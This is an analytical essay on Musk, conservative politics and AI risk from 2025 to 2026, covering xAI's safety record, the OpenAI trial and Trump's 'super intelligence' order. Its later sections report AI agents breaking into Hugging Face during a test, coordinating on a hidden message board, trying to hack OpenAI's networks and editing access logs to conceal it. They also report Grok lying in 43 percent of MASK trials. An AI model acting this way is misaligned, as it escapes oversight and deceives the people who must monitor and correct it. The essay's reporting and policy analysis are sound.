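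Others made a religious case. Joe Allen, who covers AI on Bannon's *War Room* podcast, told Woolf that building something greater than the human mind, in effect a god, was among the "most blasphemous endeavors" possible. Brendan Steinhauser, a campaign strategist who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, said evangelicals object because they believe that God made people in his image and that nothing should supersede them. Not all Christian conservatives wanted to slow AI down. A group of ministers who wrote to the White House in May said they wanted the AI revolution to accelerate, but responsibly.

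Musk had once defended a secular version of Steinhauser's view against Larry Page. Nguyen's *MAGA populists call for holy war against Big Tech* reported that Geoffrey Miller, a psychologist who spoke at NatCon, accused the AI industry of seeing humanity as a biological "bootloader" for superintelligence. Musk had used the same metaphor in 2014 to describe something he feared.

### Why the populists count Musk as part of the danger

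Many populists distrust Musk because they think he is building what he warns about, and because his remedies frighten them. He has long argued that people should merge with AI to avoid being left behind, and he founded Neuralink, which makes brain implants, partly for that purpose. Rachel Bovard, who gave NatCon's opening speech, said "there is no such thing as a transhuman conservative". Bannon told Billot that Musk wanted to "impose his freak experiments and play-act as God". Bannon's description is a little unfair to Neuralink, whose first patients were paralysed people using implants to control computers, but Musk says he hopes to go much further.

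They also disagree with him about work. Musk expects AI and robots to do most jobs, and thinks people could then live comfortably on what he calls a universal high income. Tesla began a driverless taxi service in Texas in June 2025 and is also developing humanoid robots. Hawley did not name Musk in his speech, but he said that "only humans should drive cars and trucks", a rule that would end one of Musk's main businesses. A universal high income would not satisfy Hawley, who values work for the independence it gives a man. Miller dismissed such plans as communism.

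Another objection concerns Musk's wealth. Livingston's *Bannon Talks Techno-Feudalism* quotes an interview with an Italian newspaper in which Bannon called Musk self-serving. If the danger is that a few very rich men will control AI, Musk's plan to build a better AI himself doesn't address it, however sincere he is. Musk raised the same objection when he said that Page should not control the future of AI.

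Bannon's motives were mixed. OPB's *Steve Bannon says MAGA populism will win* (2025) reports that his feud with Musk began over H-1B visas, which let companies hire skilled foreigners and which Musk said in December 2024 he would "go to war" to defend. Bannon also tolerated Musk when he was useful. He told Billot that Trump was using Musk as an "armor-piercing shell" against the federal bureaucracy, and promised to attack Musk daily only if Musk crossed the red lines further. At that point, Bannon seems to have cared more about shrinking the government than about restraining the owner of an AI company.

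Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, told Nguyen that Musk had lost the goodwill of social conservatives because of hostility to AI. Ball said they had trusted Grok more than other chatbots until xAI gave it sexualised companions. Nguyen overstated the split by describing Musk's exile from the right as permanent. Musk had lost standing with part of the right but not with Trump, whose hand he shook less than three weeks later.

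Ball also worried that nobody could have a useful policy debate with people who wanted "a sort of religious war against technology". A writer in The American Conservative called transhumanism a fringe notion that conservatives had inflated because they needed an enemy to replace communism. Both criticisms work better against Miller, who called for a holy war, than against Hawley's plan to inspect AI systems.

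### The October statement against superintelligence

On 22 October the Future of Life Institute (FLI), which had organised the pause letter, published a statement. It called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that can outperform all humans at most mental tasks. The ban would last until there was "broad scientific consensus" that such systems could be built safely, and "strong public buy-in". Unlike the pause letter, the statement set no time limit. By the end of the month almost 65,000 people had signed it, according to FLI.

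Bannon and the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck both signed. O'Brien (2025), in *Prince Harry, Meghan Markle join with Steve Bannon and Steve Wozniak*, describes their names as part of FLI's attempt to appeal to Trump's movement. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, also lists the evangelical leaders Johnnie Moore, who had advised Trump, and Walter Kim. Neither source names a Republican then serving in Congress. Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser, was among the Democrats who signed, so voters who looked at the list would have found cues from both parties.

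Musk did not sign FLI's statement on superintelligence. Broadband Breakfast's *Prince Harry, Meghan Join Call for Ban on Development of AI 'Superintelligence'* reported that FLI's president, Max Tegmark, said he had written to the heads of all the major American AI developers but hadn't expected them to agree. It also reported that xAI did not immediately answer reporters' questions. FLI still used Musk's reputation. The Daily Beast reported that the statement included remarks by Musk and Altman about the dangers of superintelligence.

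His refusal is hard to reconcile with his explanation that he founded xAI because a pause wasn't realistic. FLI was now asking for a ban that would apply to everyone, which would have removed that reason. He could still have argued that China would ignore an American ban, or that asking for one was pointless, but he had signed the pause letter even though he expected the labs to ignore it. The main difference was that by October 2025 he had a large AI company at stake.

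The statement reached conservatives through people other than Musk. Turning Point USA, the organisation Kirk had founded, reported it straightforwardly, quoting the text and listing Bannon and Beck among the signatories. The Star's *US right-wing media figures, tech pioneers call for superintelligent AI ban* (2025) took Bannon's support as a sign of growing unease about AI on the populist right.

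### Two warnings from the right

By the end of 2025, conservatives could hear at least three views on AI risk. Musk thought AI might destroy humanity and that the best protection was to have someone with the right values build it. Bannon and his allies thought nobody should build superintelligence until it was safe, least of all men like Musk. Sacks and others in the administration mostly thought such fears were exaggerated.

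Allen told Woolf he expected voters to choose among these by looking to politicians "for social proof". Trump, he said, was signalling that the technology companies were the good guys, while Blackburn, Greene and Blumenthal were signalling the opposite. This is close to Zaller's account of source cues, except that the cues conflicted within one party. Musk was also an unclear cue, because a Republican who trusted him might both worry about AI and subscribe to Grok, while one who disliked him could worry about AI partly because of him.

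This makes opinion surveys from 2025 onwards harder to interpret. If Republicans became more afraid of AI, Musk might have persuaded them, but so might Bannon, Hawley or their pastors.

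## xAI's safety record and Musk's credibility as a warner

Many of the populists who turned against Musk complained that he was building what he warned about. But building AI doesn't by itself show that he doubts the danger, since the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have all signed a statement that AI could cause extinction. A better test is how carefully xAI, which he founded in 2023, builds it. Someone who puts the chance of annihilation at 20 percent should want their company to take more precautions than its rivals, but by most outside accounts xAI has taken fewer.

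### What went wrong with Grok

On 14 May 2025 Grok, xAI's chatbot, began telling X users about "white genocide" in South Africa when they had asked about baseball and other unrelated subjects. xAI said someone had made an unauthorised change to the system prompt, the standing instructions a chatbot receives before it answers. The company promised to publish Grok's prompts, stop employees from changing them without review and have staff monitor Grok's answers around the clock. It did not name the person responsible, which was awkward because Musk, who grew up in South Africa, had accused politicians there of promoting the genocide of white people.

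A worse failure followed eight weeks later. On 8 July Grok attacked Jews and repeatedly called itself "MechaHitler". *Elon Musk says even if AI ultimately proves bad for humanity* (Hetzner, 2025) reports that xAI first said it was removing the posts and had taken steps to block hate speech before Grok posts it. On 12 July the company apologised and said that, for 16 hours, a software update had supplied Grok with old instructions not to worry about offending politically correct people and to match the tone of the posts it was answering. As a result, Grok copied extremists who wrote to it. xAI removed the instructions, and Musk said Grok had been too eager to please its users.

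xAI's account is plausible, but it fits badly with Musk's "woke AI" argument. He had blamed Google's progressive politics when Gemini drew Black German soldiers. At xAI, an instruction to be less politically correct helped to produce a chatbot that praised Hitler. The two companies had opposite politics, and neither got the behaviour it wanted. This supports the basic argument that developers can't reliably control what their systems do, whichever party they vote for.

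The third failure, at the end of 2025, hurt far more people. Users found that when they replied to a photograph on X and asked Grok to undress the person in it, Grok often published an altered picture. The research group AI Forensics studied 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok between 25 December and 1 January. Computer Weekly's *Ofcom begins investigation of explicit image generation on Grok* reports that just over half the images showed people in "minimal attire". Of these, 81 percent showed women, and 2 percent showed people who looked 18 or younger. The 2 percent figure is rough because Google's Gemini estimated the ages.

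Vergnolle (2026) writes in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* that Grok produced at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. The Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated that number from a sample of Grok's images, so "at least" is too strong, but even a tenth as many would be appalling.

xAI had blamed its own software or staff for the earlier failures. This time X blamed the users. In early January its safety account warned that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face consequences, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). Musk said that the British government wanted an excuse for censorship, and xAI answered some reporters with an automatic message that read "Legacy Media Lies". X then limited image generation to paying subscribers, and in mid-January it said it had stopped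 Grok from putting real people into revealing clothing for any user.

The warning to users was reasonable, since the people who asked for these pictures were responsible for asking. But xAI had been selling a "spicy" mode for sexual images and videos since the previous summer, and it should have expected people to try this with photographs of their classmates and colleagues.

### The official investigations

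By late 2026 neither of the main European investigations into the images had reached a decision. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened its case against X on 12 January. In October it was still gathering evidence on whether X had protected people from illegal content, according to its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026). It had dropped its questions about children's access to pornography, at least for the time being, after X fixed a fault in its age checks. Ofcom could fine X up to 10 percent of its worldwide revenue. But the law doesn't let Ofcom investigate xAI, the company that built the tool, as MLex's *UK online safety probe into X’s Grok constrained by law* (2026) explains, so the British case covers only the website that spread the images.

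The European Commission opened its own case in late January, after ordering X to keep its internal documents about Grok until the end of the year, according to The Decoder's *UK regulator investigates X over Grok AI's role in generating sexualized deepfakes*. It is asking whether X assessed Grok's risks before adding it to the site, as Nairametrics' *EU launches new investigation into X over sexual deepfakes* (2026) reports. When X limited some Grok functions to subscribers, a Commission spokesman said this changed nothing, according to the Cypriot news site Sigmalive's *Έρευνα στα συστήματα συστάσεων Grok και X βάσει του DSA*. The Commission had also fined X €120 million in December 2025, but for misleading blue checkmarks, poor advertising records and refusing data to researchers.

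X's own risk reports are the most damaging evidence so far. European law requires very large platforms to identify the risks of their services every year. Vergnolle examined X's three reports and found that X had not assessed Grok in any of them, although it had built Grok into the site. In one report, X classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item".

The chatbot's sexual images bear on whether Musk's companies look for dangers before they release a product, though the harm is far smaller than extinction and arguably irrelevant to whether AI will kill everyone. A developer would need the same habit of checking to catch a model that could design a virus or copy itself to another computer, and releasing such a model might be much harder to undo.

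### The safety framework

xAI does have a written plan for the dangers Musk talks about. It published a draft in February 2025, missed its own three-month deadline for finishing it, and adopted the *Risk Management Framework* in August. The framework covers two kinds of danger. One is misuse, mainly people getting help with biological or chemical weapons or with cyberattacks. The other is loss of control, meaning a system that acts against its developers' wishes in ways they can't stop.

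For misuse, xAI required that a model answer fewer than 1 in 20 dangerous questions. For loss of control, it used MASK, which tests whether a model under pressure will contradict what it otherwise appears to believe. Grok 4 lied 43 percent of the time on this test, which met xAI's requirement that a model lie less than half the time.

A standard that accepts an AI lying in 43 percent of difficult conversations is odd for a company whose plan for protecting humanity is an AI that cares about the truth. MASK is also a poor measure of whether people could lose control of an AI. A system might lie rarely but do so when asked whether it had disabled its own monitoring, and an honest system might still be capable of things nobody could stop. xAI said it would add thresholds based on other tests.

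Still, xAI deserves some credit for setting numerical thresholds, because many companies' thresholds are too vague for outsiders to check. It has since updated the framework, and experts who graded it for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found "some useful threat modeling". Their main complaint was that xAI had named nobody with the authority to stop a release and had no body to audit or oversee the decision, which made the thresholds "effectively non-binding". They also noted that xAI had published no results on whether its models could do AI research. Musk would presumably care about this, since a common explanation of how people might quickly lose control of AI is that it becomes able to improve itself.

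### Critics at rival laboratories

xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025, the day after the "MechaHitler" posts, without the safety report that developers usually publish with a major model, as Fortune (2025) reported. Boaz Barak, a safety researcher at OpenAI, called xAI's handling of safety "completely irresponsible". Samuel Marks, who does similar work at Anthropic, called the release "reckless".

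Barak and Marks both worked for competitors of xAI, and OpenAI was also fighting Musk in court. Barak acknowledged that he had hesitated to comment for this reason, and Marks conceded that his own company and others had problems with their releases. OpenAI had released GPT-4.1 that April without a safety report, and Google had published its report for Gemini 2.5 Pro late.

Their interest matters less than it would if they had been giving opinions about what Grok might do, because anyone could confirm that xAI had not published a report. xAI's adviser Dan Hendrycks said the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities, but it did not publish results until 20 August, six weeks after the release. The tests may have been good, but for those six weeks millions of people were using a model that Musk called the smartest in the world, and outsiders had only xAI's word that it was safe.

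### How outsiders grade xAI

In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute (FLI) gave xAI an F for safety. The company scored 0.65 on a scale where an A is worth 4 and ranked seventh of nine, ahead of only DeepSeek and Mistral. In FLI's previous index, in December 2025, it ranked fourth of eight with a grade in the D range, according to Fortune (2025).

| Area | xAI | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta |
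|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | D- | C+ | C+ | C+ | D+ |
| Current harms | F | B- | C | C | D- |
| Safety frameworks | D | B- | C+ | C | C- |
| Existential safety | F | D+ | D+ | D | F |
| Governance and accountability | F | B | C | C- | D+ |
| Information sharing | D | B+ | B- | B- | D+ |
| Overall | F | C+ | C | C | D+ |

To produce these grades, FLI's staff collected evidence on 37 indicators up to 3 June 2026. Seven outside experts then graded the areas they knew about and decided how much each indicator should count. FLI averaged their grades within each area, then averaged the six area grades.

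FLI's experts found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI or of continuing engagement with existential safety, the area most relevant to Musk. But five other companies also failed in that area, and the best grade was a D+. The experts also thought that reassuring talk from the leaders of OpenAI and Google DeepMind did not match how those companies behaved. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened earlier promises to pause if their systems became too dangerous. xAI is worse than its main American rivals, but none of them behaves as though it had solved the problem.

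FLI has its own interests. It campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, and its indicators include whether a company has endorsed its October 2025 statement and whether the company answered its survey, which xAI skipped for the first time since the first index. FLI also added two indicators this year, on safety incidents and military work, so some of xAI's fall may reflect what FLI chose to measure. But FLI got its first large donation from Musk, which gave it at least one reason to go easy on him.

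xAI does better when graders test its models instead of its management. EuroSafeAI's *Research Output* scores models on four measures drawn partly from European law. It gives Grok 4.1 Fast a B, with 66 points out of 100, compared with 67 for Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Grok 4.20 Multi-Agent gets a C, with 60. A model can score respectably on such tests even if nobody at the company has the power to delay its release.

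### The letter to investors and the departures

In February 2026 SpaceX acquired xAI, which exposed SpaceX's investors to xAI's problems. That May two former OpenAI employees, Steven Adler and Page Hedley, and several AI safety non-profits warned those investors about "unpriced risks" in a letter that WIRED described. They argued that xAI's weak precautions could bring lawsuits and regulation, and pointed out that at least 37 state attorneys general had already written to xAI about the sexualised images. They wanted SpaceX to disclose whether xAI would keep developing the most advanced models and, if so, to publish a plan for safety and governance.

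Hedley told WIRED that xAI had the worst practices of the leading developers "nearly across the board". He and Adler were launching a watchdog, Guidelight AI Standards, and could expect publicity from a fight with Musk. But the signatories weren't simply taking OpenAI's side, since one of the non-profits, Encode, had backed Musk in court when he tried to stop OpenAI from becoming a for-profit company. Encode's president, Sneha Revanur, was also one of the seven experts who graded xAI for FLI, so the letter and the grade are not fully independent.

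The signatories cited a Washington Post report that only "two or three" people worked on safety at xAI as of January. Vergnolle compares this with an estimate that Grok had 83.5 million monthly users at the end of 2025. The count may leave out engineers who worked on safety as part of another job, but the team would still be tiny even if the Post had missed ten people.

xAI was also losing its leaders. Igor Babuschkin, one of its founders, left in August 2025 to start an investment firm that would support AI safety research. By February 2026 half of the founding team had gone, and Fortune (2026) reported internal tensions over the pace of product development. More left after the merger. SOC Investment Group, a shareholder group, complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission that SpaceX hadn't mentioned this exodus in its filing, according to Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing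 Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* (2026). Most of the founders have not blamed safety, so the departures are better evidence of turmoil than of a protest.

SpaceX and xAI did not immediately answer WIRED's questions about the letter. SpaceX went public on 12 June and raised $75 billion, reportedly the most it had hoped for, so the warning can't have worried investors much.

xAI has improved in some ways. It publishes Grok's prompts, and in 2025 it signed the safety and security chapter of the European Union's code of practice for AI, which Meta refused to sign at all. The letter's signatories also acknowledged that xAI had expanded an agreement that lets the American government test its models before release. This is a real step towards the outside oversight Musk has asked for since 2014.

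### How conduct can weaken a warning

A listener who knows this record could conclude that Musk doesn't believe what he says. Someone who thought AI might kill his children would presumably not keep building it, and would employ more than three people to prevent those deaths. On this view, his warnings are boasts about how powerful his products are, and the listener has less reason to fear AI than before.

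Musk sometimes encourages this reading. At the launch of Grok 4, he said that AI would most likely be good for humanity, but that if it wasn't, "I'd at least like to be alive to see it happen". Hetzner reports that Musk also called the speed of progress "a little terrifying". He may have meant both remarks, since people can find the same thing frightening and thrilling. But a voter who heard only the first remark would not think he was describing an emergency.

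The listener could instead conclude that Musk uses his warning about extinction against his competitors. Critics said this about the pause letter in 2023, and OpenAI says it about his lawsuit. His time in government led to a new version of this criticism. In February 2025, Senator Richard Blumenthal wrote to xAI about dismissals that Musk's team was reportedly planning at the AI Safety Institute. He argued that xAI's business was "inextricably bound up" with Musk's government work (*Letter from Blumenthal to xAI*, 2025).

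If Musk is only pretending to be afraid, his warnings are not evidence of danger. But if he is using the danger to hurt OpenAI, it may still be real, and listeners should distrust only the remedies he proposes. Blumenthal evidently took the second view or something close to it, because seven months later he and Hawley introduced their bill on testing AI systems.

Musk's conduct could make people more afraid of AI. In August, Landymore (2026) called him probably the last person anyone should trust with the technology, in *Elon Musk Just Said Something About AI That's Literally Incomprehensible*. A reader who agrees has a new reason to worry about AI, which is that Musk is building it. Bannon's followers had reached the same conclusion from the right, so this effect doesn't depend on party the way the effect of his endorsement of Trump does.

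### Whether joining the race was the safer choice

Musk's defence is that he could not stop the AI race and so had to join it. He put this bluntly in August 2026 to the staff of Cursor, a coding software company that SpaceX had bought. According to a report by The Information that Landymore summarises, Musk told them that AI would inevitably become impossible for humans to control, so his company had to build it first. Landymore thinks this makes no sense, because if nobody can control AI, it shouldn't matter who builds it first.

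One defense of xAI is that if the first very powerful AI will escape human control whoever makes it, its values might matter enormously, and Musk thinks he would give it better ones. Parents likewise can't control a grown child, but they can influence what sort of adult the child becomes. The argument is coherent, but it depends on xAI being good at instilling values. A few old instructions were enough to make Grok, which was supposed to seek truth, praise Hitler during a 16-hour period. xAI's trouble instilling values in a chatbot gives little reason for confidence that it could do so in a system it expects to lose control of.

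Musk couldn't stop the AI race alone, and the laboratories ignored the pause letter he signed. He later had far more influence as Trump's donor and adviser, but used little of it on AI risk.

Joining the race may also speed it up, an objection critics raised to the founding of OpenAI. xAI lost $6.4 billion from operations in 2025 on revenue of $3.2 billion, and SpaceX told investors that it planned to scale Grok up to "multiple trillions of parameters", according to *xAI burned $6.4B last year* (2026). Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and more of them usually require more computing power. Musk could reply that Google and OpenAI would have moved just as fast without him. That may be right, but if xAI is too far behind to speed up the race, it is probably also too far behind to build the first powerful AI and give it better values.

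Musk's business decisions are also hard to reconcile with the defence. In 2026 SpaceX agreed to sell a large share of its computing capacity to Anthropic, and the signatories of the investor letter said this left it unclear whether xAI was still competing at the frontier. Anthropic has the best safety grade of the nine companies, so a person worried about extinction might welcome the deal, but he would not supply a rival if he believed his own company had to develop advanced AI first.

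Even if Musk was right to join, his defence explains only why xAI exists, not why it released Grok 4 without a safety report or had so few people working on safety. Hiring fifty more safety researchers at a million dollars a year each would have cost less than 1 percent of what xAI lost in 2025.

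## 2026: The OpenAI trial, the calls to slow down and the name "super intelligence"

### Musk v. OpenAI

Musk repeated his warning under oath at the trial of his lawsuit against OpenAI, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, which began in Oakland, California, on 28 April 2026. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #73*, he claimed he had donated $38 million for a non-profit to develop AI safely. He said Altman and Brockman had betrayed that mission by converting OpenAI into a for-profit company, by then worth more than $850 billion. Altman denied promising Musk that OpenAI would stay a non-profit, and said Musk had speculated about passing control of a for-profit version to his children.

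Brockman's private diary was Musk's most useful evidence. In January 2018 Brockman had told the other founders that their duty was to humanity. Within weeks he was asking himself "what will take me to $1B?", and he also wrote that it would be wrong to "steal the nonprofit" from Musk. The diary makes it easier to believe Brockman wanted to get rich, but it doesn't show that anyone promised Musk anything. Musk himself had tried to make OpenAI part of Tesla, a for-profit company.

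Musk acknowledged in his testimony that xAI had learned from the models of OpenAI, the company he was accusing of abandoning safety. A lawyer asked whether xAI had "distilled" OpenAI's technology, meaning trained a model to imitate the outputs of OpenAI's models. Musk answered that AI companies generally do this to one another and, when pressed, said "partly".

He also told the court that AI "could kill us all", and urged the world to aim for a future like *Star Trek* rather than *Terminator*, according to the Miami Herald's *Elon Musk's 4 court words just changed the AI debate*. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers cut him off and called a break. Once the jury had left, she told him he had made his "little statement" and was "instructed not to talk about extinction again". This was reasonable, because the jury had to decide whether OpenAI's leaders had broken an agreement with Musk, which didn't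 depend on whether AI could be deadly.

The Miami Herald predicted that politicians would quote Musk's four words in committee hearings and said strict federal licensing had become more likely. By September the president was calling such warnings a hoax, which makes the prediction look optimistic.

On 18 May, after deliberating for less than two hours, the jury unanimously found against Musk because he had sued too late. He called this a "technicality" and said he would appeal. He was right in the sense that the jury never ruled on his main accusation, that Altman and Brockman had betrayed OpenAI's mission, so the verdict doesn't clear them of it.

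### The same odds and a different conclusion

Musk's stated odds of catastrophe have changed little since he began giving numbers. In September 2023 he called the chance of AI killing everyone low but above zero. He later put it at 10 to 20 percent. In February 2025 he told Joe Rogan that it was 20 percent, with an 80 percent chance of a good outcome, and that he expected nothing in between, according to VietTimes' *Elon Musk dự đoán thế giới “có 20% khả năng*.

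In July 2026 Musk discussed the subject with Zanny Minton Beddoes, the editor of The Economist. IBTimes UK's *'Humans Won't Be in Charge in 10 Years'* (2026) reports that he repeated the range of 10 to 20 percent. The Hungarian newspaper Népszava reports only that he didn't withdraw it.

Strangely, the range stayed the same while Musk's other forecasts changed. In 2024 he thought AI might surpass human intelligence by the end of 2025, and in early 2025 he expected it to take another year or two. A delay should lower the risk somewhat by giving researchers more time, while evidence of AI systems escaping their makers' control should raise it. The range also has no time limit, unlike Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of roughly 10 percent within three decades. It is probably best read as "a serious chance" rather than the result of a calculation.

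His view of what to do did change. He told Beddoes that he couldn't see "any way to really stop this incredible momentum", and that the most likely result was "incredible abundance for all". Beddoes recalls that he used to favour a pause and now talks about the technology's enormous benefits, according to *Je Musk zodpovědný vůči AI, ale hovoří nezodpovědné nesmysly o Evropě?*, Patria.cz's summary of her account of the interview.

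IBTimes UK calls this a change of emphasis, not a reversal. That is a fair description of his views about the danger, but he seems to have reversed himself on whether to stop development. When he launched xAI in 2023, he said he would pause the development of superintelligence if he could. In July 2026, according to Népszava, he said that even if a stop button existed, people probably shouldn't press it.

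This undermines his usual defence of xAI, that nobody can stop the race so he had to join it. Someone who wouldn't stop the race even if he could has decided that the gamble is worth taking. Plenty of people might agree, especially those with an illness that AI could cure, but he would be accepting a 10 to 20 percent chance of catastrophe on behalf of everyone else too.

He also expected people to lose control of the world within a decade. That is one of the outcomes he used to warn about, but he no longer treats it as a disaster in itself, so his 10 to 20 percent estimate apparently covers only the chance that things go badly afterward.

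Beddoes also challenged Musk about his politics. He said he wanted secure borders, safe cities and sensible government spending, and asked what was far-right about that. She replied that he had also written that civil war in Britain was inevitable. Afterwards she described his approach to AI as responsible and his comments on Europe as misleading and irresponsible. She had just questioned him on both subjects, but a voter who knows Musk mainly from his posts about Europe has less reason to judge them separately.

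### "Dario is right"

By September the danger was easier to illustrate than when Musk compared AI to a demon. In July, during a cybersecurity test, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. HotHardware's *Trump Roasts NVIDIA CEO On Stage, Says AI Doom Is A Hoax* reports that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents set up a hidden message board to coordinate. Agents also tried to hack OpenAI's own networks and edited access logs to hide what they were doing.

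Then Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic and accused the leading laboratories of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment, agreed with him that AI could kill all humans, and put the chance above 10 percent within the next decade. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower development of AI capabilities. He suggested that laboratories let outside evaluators work inside them to check their safety practices.

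Musk wrote on X, "Dario is right". Altman also agreed, but added that setting a pace did not mean stopping.

Musk's three words committed him to very little. He didn't say when or how much xAI would slow down, and in the same month he promised to "keep accelerating". The two statements are compatible if he would slow down once everyone else did. That is a respectable position for someone in a race, but it also lets him endorse a slowdown indefinitely without changing anything.

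He was more specific on 14 September at the All-In Summit, a technology conference in Los Angeles. Asked whether AI would kill everyone within ten years, he joked that everybody dies eventually. He then said it would be bad if AI took over military systems and, for example, ordered a nuclear launch, according to TRT Haber. He had heard that these systems are not connected to the internet, but he suspected that they still get occasional software updates.

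Musk told the audience to read about the Hugging Face incident, and concluded that any sufficiently intelligent model seems to try to escape its constraints. Incidents at two companies can't show that this is true of every model. He also said the agents had gained administrator access to OpenAI's servers, but HotHardware describes only an attempt. Still, agents had attacked real computers without their makers' permission, which is far better evidence than anything he could offer in 2014.

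He proposed that xAI, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and three or four leading Chinese companies test one another's models before release. In La Tercera's *Elon Musk propone que las grandes empresas de IA prueben los modelos*, he compared this to having competitors mark your homework instead of marking it yourself. He admitted it wouldn't be perfect, but thought it would find many more problems.

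Soha's *Elon Musk công khai ý tưởng về tương lai công nghệ AI* (2026) reports that he had made the same suggestion to The Economist in July, saying that each test could take one or two weeks and that he was willing to set aside his dispute with Altman for it.

The idea has advantages. Rival laboratories have the expertise to find faults in a model and a commercial reason to look hard for them. Companies could start without waiting for a law or a treaty. xAI, which has a poor safety record, would also have to submit to testing by people who don't depend on Musk for their jobs.

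But it would come too late for an accident like the one in July, because those agents did their damage while OpenAI was testing them. Evaluators inside a laboratory, as Amodei suggested, would be more likely to notice trouble at that stage. A tester could also use its early access to distil a rival's model, a practice Musk had testified in April was common. A competitor that found something dangerous could raise the alarm but couldn't stop the release, and the public would have trouble telling whether it was exaggerating.

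None of Musk's rivals had accepted the proposal when he spoke. He thought China would probably agree, according to Digi24's *Companiile americane și chineze de IA, față în față*. Experts, however, thought Trump and China's leader, Xi Jinping, were unlikely to reach a sweeping deal on AI when they met the following week (Ruberry, 2026, *Musk calls for cooperation between US, China AI labs*).

Musk also asked much less of the American government in this plan than in his earlier ones. He had once wanted a regulatory agency, and in 2024 he backed a state law with fines. Now he wanted companies to check one another, so he could say that AI was very dangerous without asking Trump for anything. The day after he spoke, Kevin Hassett, director of Trump's National Economic Council, said the private sector was the right place to deal with worries about AI.

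### Trump's "hoax" and the White House accord

Trump responded to the calls for restraint in a series of social media posts the same Monday. He called the warnings part of a "sick conspiracy", described himself as the "Hoax Buster", and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. He then phoned Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, who was on stage at the All-In Summit. Trump said, "The whole thing is a hoax," as Huang held his phone to the microphone so the audience could hear.

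Basu (2026) argues in *I am the Hoax Buster* that Trump was putting a long and complicated debate into the partisan language he uses for everything else. Trump put fear of AI in the same category as the Russia investigation, climate change and his impeachments, and accused Democrats of stoking it. His adviser David Sacks had already blamed this fear on a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex" that included former Biden officials.

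Trump had sounded different in May, when he said after a summit in Beijing that he and Xi had "talked about possibly working together for guardrails".

Trump's main argument was that slowing down would hand America's lead to China. Amodei called this the hardest dilemma. Musk's proposal was partly an answer to it, since Chinese companies would have to submit to the same tests. Trump also asked why chief executives would seek rules that could cripple their own companies. He meant this as a reason for suspicion, but it is a better reason to believe them, because people usually lie to gain something.

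Trump's posts targeted Musk's position as well as Democrats. The Indian Express' *‘A sick conspiracy’* (2026) describes them as a reply to Amodei, Altman and Musk. *Trump ironizează avertismentele privind AI*, a Romanian news report, covers both Trump's dismissal and Musk's remark at the same conference that AI could obviously be very dangerous, but quotes no reply from Musk to the president. Republicans who followed the conference heard opposing views on AI's dangers from two of the best-known people on their side.

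Two weeks later the two men were cooperating. On 29 September Musk and five other technology leaders went to lunch at the White House and signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They agreed to set up internal controls to stop their AI agents from hacking other systems, and to have independent auditors check that their models were "operating as intended", according to The Indian Express. The accord is voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding".

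A good auditor could make a difference at xAI, which had nobody overseeing its release decisions when outside experts graded it that summer. But a company that ignored the accord would face only embarrassment. Under SB 1047, which Musk had supported two years earlier, California could have sued such a company. The accord is also hard to reconcile with Trump's claim that the danger is a hoax, because it commits companies to preventing the kind of incident Hugging Face suffered.

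### How "super intelligence" became a party word

Musk had used the word "superintelligence" since his first public warnings, always for a hypothetical AI that outperforms people. As late as October 2025 the word was not partisan, and Steve Bannon and Susan Rice both signed the statement against building such a system.

In September 2026 Trump adopted "super intelligence" as a better name for AI in general. Raw Story's *Trump scoffs at AI apocalypse warnings and vows to hit the gas* (2026) reported that he was already using it on 21 September, when he again mocked the idea of robots attacking people. He told the United Nations General Assembly that all American government documents would use "super" in place of "artificial", and he signed an order to that effect on the day of the accord. According to The Indian Express, he reasoned that the technology goes well beyond copying or automating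 particular human mental skills.

Trump's order requires federal agencies to write "super intelligence", or "SI", in official documents and to drop the older terms. His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, has 60 days to propose a legal definition. Until then, SI means whatever American law already defines as AI, according to *Elon Musk says SpaceXAI will be renamed SpaceXSI after Trump’s AI order* (Constantin, 2026).

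Musk followed on 4 October, posting that there would be no more AI and that SI was better. When someone on X asked whether SpaceXAI could become SpaceXSI, he replied, "Yes, we will make that change," but gave no date. It would be the company's third name of the year, since xAI had become SpaceXAI in July. Huang had already suggested calling data centres "superintelligence factories".

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, then ordered state agencies to say only "artificial intelligence". "Super intelligence is clearly not coming from the White House," he said. Federal and Californian state officials now have to use different terms for the same software, "SI" because of a Republican president and "AI" because of a Democratic governor.

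Neither order changes what a company may build, but each gives people a way to show which side they are on. An article about "SI" now gives readers a source cue in its first line, before the writer has taken any position on the technology. Ordinary voters may not have noticed yet, and people who keep saying "AI" out of habit aren't declaring themselves Democrats. "SI" is a stronger political signal, because at the moment almost the only reason to use it for ordinary software is that Trump wants people to.

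Musk had talked about superintelligence for twelve years, so he had more reason than most to adopt the term, and he might just like it. But his promise to rename his company came five days after Trump's order, and the new name was an easy way to please a president who had once threatened his government contracts.

The change could also make the warning harder to express. People who want to ban superintelligence use the word for a system that might escape human control. If "super intelligence" also covers a program that recommends films, their demand sounds absurd, and they need a new word for what they fear.

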